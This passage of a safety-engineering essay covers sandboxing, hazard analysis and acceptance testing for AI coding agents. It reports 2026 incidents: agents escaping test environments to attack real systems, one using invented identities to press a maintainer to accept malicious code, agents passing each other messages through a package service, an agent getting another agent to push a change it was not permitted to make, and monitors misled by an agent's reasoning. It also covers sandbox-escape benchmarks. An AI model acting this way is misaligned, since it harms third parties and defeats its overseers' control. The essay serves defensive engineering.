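The strictest option is to apply a standard such as IEC 61508 to all the software around an agent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed this, even after the incidents of 2026, but there is a serious argument for it. A capable agent tests everything it can reach, so developers can't know in advance which component safety will depend on. OpenAI warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. If any component can be the weak point, applying strict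 rules to only some of them gives developers false confidence.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also offers evidence that a fast-moving company can slow down when it has to. It describes how the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, had multiplied faster than staff could check them. Anthropic wrote a specification for them, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. This process resembles the change control of a safety standard, though some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

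### The case for ordinary practice

Most teams instead rely on ordinary good practice, such as code review, automated tests and quick bug fixes. Agent software changes too fast for certification. CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* reports that Anthropic patched dozens of vulnerabilities in Claude Code between April and early June 2026. If certifying each patch had taken months, users would have been running software with known flaws in the meantime.

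The standards also assume that someone can specify what the software should do. "Fix this bug without breaking anything else" is a reasonable instruction to an agent, but nobody could trace it to a complete set of tests.

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes how fast development can still be careful. Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and several narrowly focused review agents check each change. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but would still have let about two thirds through.

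Clinton doesn't treat all code alike, however. Anthropic ranks its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval.

### The case for a small strict core

One compromise is to apply the strict rules only to the code that enforces limits and let everything else change freely. Anderson's panel recommended something similar in 1972, because a small mechanism is easier to analyse. The compromise also answers both practical objections to the standards, because a rule such as "write only inside the repository" stays the same when the model changes and is short enough to specify.

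astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, makes a similar recommendation for software in general. It treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for mathematical proof, provided there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the proved versions.

It is hard to decide what belongs in the core. A path checker may be only a few hundred lines long, but it relies on the kernel, on manually entered settings, and perhaps on a forgotten package server.

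### Custom parts and settings that load too early

In Anthropic's experience, established components held up but the custom proxy in Cowork failed, which supports using software that others have already tested heavily. The company concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one a developer has built in-house.

This is good advice, but it partly reflects where people look. Anthropic had expected the established components to be strong and concentrated its reviews on the newer ones. Established components fail too, as the 2026 flaw in KVM showed. A mature product can also be weak if developers use it for a purpose its makers didn't intend. The component that failed in OpenAI's July incident was a commercial package manager, which companies normally use to store and deliver software, not to contain hostile agents.

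The start-up flaw in Claude Code let a repository's settings run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It was one of three similar flaws that outside researchers reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting local connections as they would a request from the internet.

Better testing of individual functions might not have found these flaws, because the mistake was in the order of two steps that were each correct. The code that read the settings could have worked as its author intended.

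### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or computer systems during security tests. The causes differed more than early reports suggested.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and it broke into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also reached the internet from a misconfigured environment at Irregular and attacked a real website.

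In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The company had originally described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

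A low incident rate can hide a control that doesn't work at all. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which would meet the SIL 4 limit if read as a failure rate. But the network barrier was missing from the affected environment the whole time, so the control failed whenever a model tested it. The rate was low because most models never looked for a way out.

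The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access deliberately, so they could download tools, and not through a misconfigured barrier. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A safety standard would treat a new model as a modification and require the hazard analysis to be reopened.

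Clinton gives an example from Anthropic of a model upgrade that changed a system's behaviour. An agent that investigates faults had no permission to change code. After an upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. A human reviewer caught the change. The first agent's permissions had not changed, but it had got around them through its access to a more powerful agent.

In OpenAI's July incident, agents actually escaped their test environments. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the environments had no direct internet access, but the agents could use an internal package service that did. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI normally monitors the written reasoning of many of its agents, but those monitors weren't running on these tests.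 The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't learn how significant it was.

HAZOP's guide words lead quite directly to the questions that these organisations needed to ask.

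| Guide word | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if the test environment isn't cut off from the internet? | Irregular's misconfigured environment |
| Before | What if the program reads a project's settings before the user trusts the folder? | Claude Code's start-up flaws |
| Other than | What if an approved connection leads to an account other than the user's? | The Cowork leak |
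| As well as | What if the package service can do something as well as deliver packages? | OpenAI's July incident |
| More | What if the next model is more capable than the one we assessed? | AISI's tests |
| Late | What if a warning reaches the right person weeks late? | OpenAI's early signs in May |

These questions look easier in hindsight than they were. A real analysis would produce hundreds of others, most of which would turn up nothing useful. But some take little effort to answer. A script inside the test environment could have tried to open an outside website before each run, and Irregular now says evaluations need a more systematic check before every run.

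### How independent two controls really are

Anthropic says its evaluations had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Safety engineers usually address this by adding a second control that fails independently of the first. If two checkers each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their misses were independent, about 3% of those actions would get past both.

Language models make that independence hard to achieve. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents at Irregular. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the most worrying incident, because Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this claim, repeating the agent's mistake. A firewall does not read a model's reasoning, so it could not have been misled this way. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an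 action before it happens, did catch the behaviour reliably.

OpenAI now aims for controls that don't depend on one another. High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. The company also blocks indirect routes to the internet, such as the one through the package service. Because any small change can open a gap, OpenAI plans to have AI agents continually attack the environment to check that the limits still hold.

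On this evidence, a small strict core is the best of the three options, but only if it includes its own settings and any service the agent can reach. Hazard analysis and change control also have to cover the whole system, because most of these failures arose between components or when circumstances changed. Ordinary practice had not caught them, and certifying every line of code would have done little about a connection that someone had left open.

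### Whether AI has made proofs affordable

Cost has always been the strongest objection to strict engineering. Proving security properties of software used to take years of expert effort, and the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

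The project worked around missing specifications by starting from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test provides evidence only about the inputs it tries. The researchers turned each test into a general statement, roughly "this program doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB", and Claude proved it, which provides a guarantee rather than a tendency, in the terms used for containment.

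Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

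Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a small, verified program checks every step and rejects any that are wrong. If the model makes something up, it has to try again. Reviewers don't have to read the proof and can concentrate on whether it proves the right statement.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only those entry points, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The guarantees are therefore narrower than the phrase "123 secure libraries" suggests. A laptop with an Intel or Apple chip runs different compiled code, so the proofs don't directly apply to it, though its user still benefits from the fixes.

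A program can also be free of crashes and still do harm. Cowork's proxy could have run without crashing while it let the user's files through. The useful property to prove would have been that every request the proxy forwards to Anthropic carries the current session's token. This rule is short and probably provable, but Anthropic added it only after someone had shown what could happen without it. Proof makes it easier to show that code follows a rule, but engineers still need hazard analysis to identify the rule.

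Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security could come to depend on proofs instead of a race to patch flaws. Galois works in formal verification and would benefit if that happened. For now, the idea is most convincing for small pieces of enforcement code, such as a path checker, an egress filter or an interpreter. OpenNET reports that the same project produced a Rust interpreter for part of Python and applied the verification tool Verus to it. A verified interpreter of this kind could reduce the remaining doubt about Monty.

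Proofs that take little effort to produce would also weaken the argument that strict standards are too slow for agents. A team could have a model repair the proof each time the enforcement code changed, and release the new version only after the checker accepted the proof. How reliably this works on code that changes every week is still an open question.

### What a rewrite in Rust does and doesn't fix

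AI has also reduced the work of moving existing code to a safer language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting the JavaScript runtime Bun from Zig to Rust. Sumner moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days by supervising a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which develops Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this isn't a neutral demonstration.

The motive for rewriting Bun in Rust was reliability. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes", and Sumner attributed the crashes to Bun's mixture of automatic and manual memory management. Willison also found that Claude Code already contains the Rust version, so the software beneath a widely used agent changed language within months. Earlier teams might have rejected such a change as too expensive.

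Memory safety matters most where hostile code can attack the boundary that contains it. The flaws in isolated-vm and in Firecracker's optional device connection were memory errors, and memory-safe code can prevent many of these. But Firecracker and Monty were both already written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and the first escape from Monty went through blocks where programmers had suspended Rust's checks.

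Rust would not have prevented the Cowork leak, the trust-prompt flaws or the open connection at Irregular, or stopped a developer from marking Semantic Kernel's file-copying helper as a tool. A faithful port also keeps the original program's logic errors, and the new version hasn't been through the years of attacks that exposed the old one's weaknesses. A rewrite of an agent's outer boundary should therefore pass the same hostile testing as any other new component before it replaces one that has withstood attacks.

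### Moving a prototype into service

Before the repair agent goes into regular use, its owner should be able to complete these steps. Several come from changes Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI made after their incidents.

1. Write down what the agent must never do. Apply the guide words to each step of its work, and name the person who accepts the risks that remain.
2. List everything that has to work for the limits to hold, including settings, package servers and other agents that it can contact.
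3. Use established sandboxes and hypervisors for the purpose their makers intended. Keep custom enforcement code short, and have someone other than its author try to defeat it.
4. Leave a repository's settings and scripts unread until the user has agreed to trust it.
5. Put at least two controls between the agent and each serious harm. Check that they don't rely on the same service, password or model.
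6. Test the limits from inside before each run, by trying to write outside the repository and connect to an unapproved address. If either attempt succeeds, don't start the agent. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
7. Phrase limits in the prompt as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", because the second may turn out to be false and lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.
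8. Give the agent an acceptable way to give up. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Some bug reports will be impossible to resolve too.
9. Decide who receives an alert and when that person must stop the agent. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Practise the shutdown, including any jobs the agent has started on other machines.
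10. Start with a trial period in which a person approves every change. Anthropic does this with new review agents and deliberately gives them malicious changes to catch. After the trial, keep checking a sample of the agent's work.
11. List the events that reopen the analysis, such as a new model, tool, approved website or supporting service, and keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same checks.

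## Testing whether a limit holds

An owner deciding whether to accept a finished agent system needs better evidence than its documentation or a trial period without incidents. One source is a denial test, in which the tester attempts a harmless version of a forbidden action and checks that the system refuses it. For example, a script could try to create an empty file in the developer's home folder.

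### Turning requirements into statements that can fail

"The agent runs in a sandbox" is hard to test because it names nothing that mustn't happen. For the repair agent, the owner could turn the four requirements into these statements:

- After a job, no file outside the repository has changed, and neither have protected files inside it, such as Git's hooks.
- No process that the agent started can contact a test server that isn't on the approved list, or send a planted fake password to a stranger's account on an approved one.
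- Every action in a fixed script appears in the log, and no process that the agent started can change an entry.
- Ten seconds after a stop command, none of the agent's processes or GPU jobs is still running.

The second statement is weaker than "sends no private data out", because an agent could reword or compress real data in more ways than anyone can test.

Wording a requirement precisely can also reveal that a product breaks it while working as designed. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to a temporary folder as well as the project. According to Anthropic, when a developer works in a linked worktree (a second working copy that shares the same Git history), commands can also write to the main repository's `.git` folder, except for its hooks and settings. The owner has to either list these extra writable locations as exceptions in the requirement or choose a stricter configuration.

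### Listing the routes to each effect

For each forbidden effect, the tester lists the ways an agent could cause it and writes a test for each. Past failures supply much of the list:

- Other tools. The shell, the built-in file editor and a local MCP server may follow different rules.
- Child processes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that the test runners and package managers Codex starts inherit its limits. A tester can check this with a script that starts a second program and then exits.
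- Local services. A database, a debugger or Docker may act for the agent outside the sandbox.
- Approved destinations. The test should use an account other than the user's.
- Links that lead out of the repository.
- Exceptions, such as retries outside the sandbox.
- Files that another program uses later. This test needs two stages. The agent writes a harmless instruction in one session, and the tester then runs the build, opens the editor or starts a new session to find out whether anything carries it out. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a session able to write its own configuration can leave behind instructions that run unsandboxed at the next launch.

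Testers should not derive their test cases only from the control's own rules. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests on 237 agent definitions in seven products' formats. The testers altered approved files, gave read-only agents forbidden tools, and wrote commands that matched the patterns on a blocklist. Testing with matching commands can confirm that the blocklist works as written, but it can't reveal dangerous commands that the blocklist omits. The paper calls this conformance testing and doesn't present it as evidence of effectiveness in real use.

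The tester should try the same list of routes on every supported platform, starting from identical files. *SideKernel* (2026), which compares sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, tests each product on a fresh copy of the same directory. It calls its tests "extensive, but not exhaustive", and no list of routes is exhaustive either.

### Checking that the control caused the refusal

A forbidden action can fail because the test script has a typo or the test server is down. The tester should therefore first run each test on a disposable machine with the control turned off and confirm that the action succeeds.

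In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 Python tests for systems that run code from language models. The tests try to read system information, change files, contact outside services and cause damage, such as by filling the disk. The researchers ran them on Dyff, an AI evaluation platform that runs untrusted code in gVisor and blocks nearly all network traffic. Every attempt at outside communication failed on Dyff but succeeded on an ordinary research laptop, which showed that the tests could detect an open connection. The tests also revealed that untrusted code on Dyff could read keys in environment variables, which led the team to review whether the code needed them.

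SandboxEval records "Denied" both when the code hits a permission error and when it doesn't return the expected result, so a broken test can be mistaken for a refusal. For risky actions, the researchers checked permissions or tried a milder substitute, because they didn't yet know whether the platform was safe. A tester with a disposable machine and fake files can attempt the real action.

The developers' *Sandbox threat model* for Codewhale, another coding agent, notes that even a generic "Permission denied" error doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked a command. The user's account may have lacked permission anyway. Comparing runs with and without the sandbox shows whether the sandbox was responsible.

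The model's behaviour can also make a test result hard to interpret. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, ran 23 tests on Codex and Claude Code, first without added controls and then with them. The tests used planted secrets and known malicious content, and each could end in a pass, a fail or a mixed result. A result was mixed if, for example, the model received a malicious instruction but ignored it. Random variation in the models' behaviour made some results inconsistent. The best configurations reached an adjusted score of 100%, but Gore designed the tests to show only whether a control works at a basic level.

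If the model declines a request, the sandbox isn't tested, and the tester should record the result as unknown. To avoid this, the tester can put the forbidden action in the project's test suite, which the agent runs as part of an ordinary job. Typing the command by hand may not test the sandbox. In Claude Code, for example, commands that the user types at the shell prompt usually run outside it.

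A system that refuses everything would pass every denial test, so the owner also has to check that the agent can still work. *Permission Denied* (2026) introduces Boundary-Bench, which runs existing coding benchmarks with and without limits on the network, files and privileges. It compares how often the agent succeeds and what each run costs. The owner could make the same comparison with a few dozen old bug reports.

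### Removing each supporting component

A control fails closed if the system refuses to act when part of the control is missing. To test this, the tester removes one component at a time from a disposable copy of the system and gives the agent an ordinary job. The components might include the sandbox program, the system-call filter, the network proxy, the log server, the checker model and the settings file. The tester should also stop or remove each component during a job, because a check at start-up can't detect a proxy that crashes an hour later.

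How an agent should respond when a component is unavailable depends on the component. Without its sandbox program, the agent shouldn't run any commands. Without the proxy, it can keep editing files but shouldn't reach the network. If the owner requires a complete record, the agent should stop when it loses the log server.

Products respond differently when a sandbox is unavailable. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code exits only when the owner has turned on `failIfUnavailable`, and this setting may not cover the optional filter for Unix sockets. Codewhale runs commands without a sandbox if its check of the macOS sandbox fails.

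Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime does not start if its settings file is invalid. But if the default file is missing, it starts with strict built-in limits (no network access and few writable folders) and without the owner's rules. Anthropic therefore advises, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded."

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

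*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. TACIT, which seals private data with Scala types, had 131 clean trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.3%. For the 11 trials in which the user asked for the secrets, the approximation gives 27% and the exact formula gives 24%. Showing a failure rate below 1%, the upper limit for SIL 2, would take about 300 clean trials.

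The 2.3% figure makes these trials look like stronger evidence for the control than they are, because Odersky and colleagues found that nearly all the injections failed even when nothing protected the secrets. The 11 direct requests are a better test of the control, but they are too few to rule out a failure rate of 24%.

Repeating an identical test adds little when the control is a fixed rule. If the kernel blocks the creation of a file once, it will normally do so a thousand times, and the resulting 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate applies only to that way of creating the file. Repetition is more useful when something varies between runs, such as the model's choices or the timing of two processes.

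The type checker applies its rule to every program it accepts, so a type-checked property depends on the correctness of the trusted parts, such as the compiler, rather than on the number of trials. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) contains a proof in Lean that a formal model of Scala's capture checking is type-safe, but the proof doesn't cover the compiler that developers run. Someone testing TACIT should focus on what its guarantee excludes, such as external commands, and check after each compiler update that the compiler still rejects a set of forbidden programs.

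### Attackers who learn from each refusal

The 3/*n* bound applies only if future attempts resemble the tested ones. An attacker learns from each refusal and tries something different, so the chance of success changes between attempts. If 1 route in 100 is open, a tester who picks routes at random succeeds about 1% of the time, but an attacker may find the open route on the tenth try and then use it every time.

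SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from AISI and the University of Oxford, tests this kind of persistence. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. For each task, the researchers planted a known weakness in a container's settings, its supporting software or the kernel. The model gets a shell inside the container and instructions to escape, but nobody tells it which weakness is present. It succeeds if it retrieves a file from outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape doesn't endanger real systems. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that the institute keeps a second set of tests private.

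In the first round, each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The largest models usually escaped through common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty, and no model solved a task in the two hardest groups. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model's failure at one token budget doesn't rule out a weakness.

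Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once, including the hardest ones, which no model had solved in the first round. The paper compares this with Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 56% of its attempts, but that comparison exaggerates the change because Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens and "at least once" is an easier standard.

The models' failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a sandbox is strong. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it had used up its budget. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crashed sandbox. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes because models used them.

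The benchmark measures models, so an owner can't use its scores to judge whether a particular sandbox is safe. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes an agent's skill at exploiting existing weaknesses from the properties of a sandbox that determine how many weaknesses it has and how easily an agent can reach them. Another benchmark, RedCode, instead uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether agents will run or write risky code, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

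An owner can still use SandboxEscapeBench's design by putting the real configuration inside a disposable virtual machine, planting a file outside the agent's sandbox, and giving the strongest available model a large budget to retrieve it.

### An acceptance test for the repair agent

Suppose the owner wants to run the repair agent in Claude Code on a Mac and on an Ubuntu 24.04 server. Both machines use the same settings file, which turns the sandbox on. The results in this table are illustrative.

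| Test | Required result | Mac | Ubuntu server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a simple bug and run the tests | Works | Works | Works |
| Test script creates a file in the home folder | Refused | Refused | File appears |
| Child process of the script does the same | Refused | Refused | File appears |
| Test script contacts an unapproved test server | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives | Request arrives |
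| Test script changes a Git hook | Refused | Refused | Hook changes |
| Test script deletes a log entry on another machine | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Owner stops the agent during a background job | Job ends | Job ends | Job ends |
| Agent starts with a sandbox component missing | Agent exits | Not tested | Agent starts |

The server is running every command without a sandbox because bubblewrap isn't installed. This isn't apparent from the agent's ordinary work, since it still fixes the bug, the tests pass, and it may even hit fewer errors than on the Mac. Two of the safety tests also pass, because the log server enforces one limit and the scaffolding enforces the other. But every test that relies on the sandbox fails, which suggests that the whole sandbox is missing rather than that one rule is wrong.

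The owner should reject the server for now. Before installing bubblewrap, the owner should turn on `failIfUnavailable` and restart Claude Code to confirm that the agent exits. The owner can then install bubblewrap and the security profile it needs to create namespaces on Ubuntu 24.04. Claude Code checks for missing packages only at start-up, so it needs another restart before the tester repeats all the tests in the table. If the owner installed bubblewrap first, every other test might pass, but the next missing package could silently turn the sandbox off again.

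The Mac result marked "not tested" should remain an open item. Seatbelt is part of macOS, so the tester can't simply uninstall it. A quick test from inside the sandbox before each job would reduce the risk on both machines.

### Repeating the tests after updates

Test results apply only to the versions tested, so the tester should record the versions of the kernel, runtime, browser, agent software and model. An update to any of them is a reason to run the tests again.

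Updates to Claude Code have tightened some of its sandbox's limits and loosened another. Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's proxy would connect to any address an approved hostname resolved to, including one on the user's own machine. It now usually refuses such local addresses. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could allow retries outside the sandbox even if the user's own settings had turned them off. Version 2.1.260 loosened strict mode, which used to sandbox user-typed commands in every session and now does so only in some.

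A new model doesn't change how the kernel responds to a fixed test, but it may find escape routes that nobody has listed. After a model update, the tester should also repeat the open-ended escape attempts and add a permanent test for each new route found.

### Signs that a control exists only on paper

- Nobody can name the component that refuses the action. Codewhale's source code includes a system-call filter and plans for a Windows helper, but neither takes part when the agent runs a command. Its developers warn users not to treat such code as evidence of a restriction.
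- Approval prompts or command rules take the place of a boundary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that OpenCode checks commands but doesn't isolate them. Hermes leaves isolation to whichever of six execution systems the user connects. The developers of a third agent, Pi, decided against a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".
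- A status page reports that a sandbox is available, which doesn't prove that it confined a particular command.
- The denial tests give the same results when the tester turns the control off.
- The product supports three operating systems, but the tests cover one.
- The rule exists only in the prompt, or in a file that the agent can edit.
- A missing component produces a warning, and the agent carries on.
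- The exceptions cover tools that the agent uses every day, such as all Docker commands.
- The test report has no version numbers, or predates the current model.
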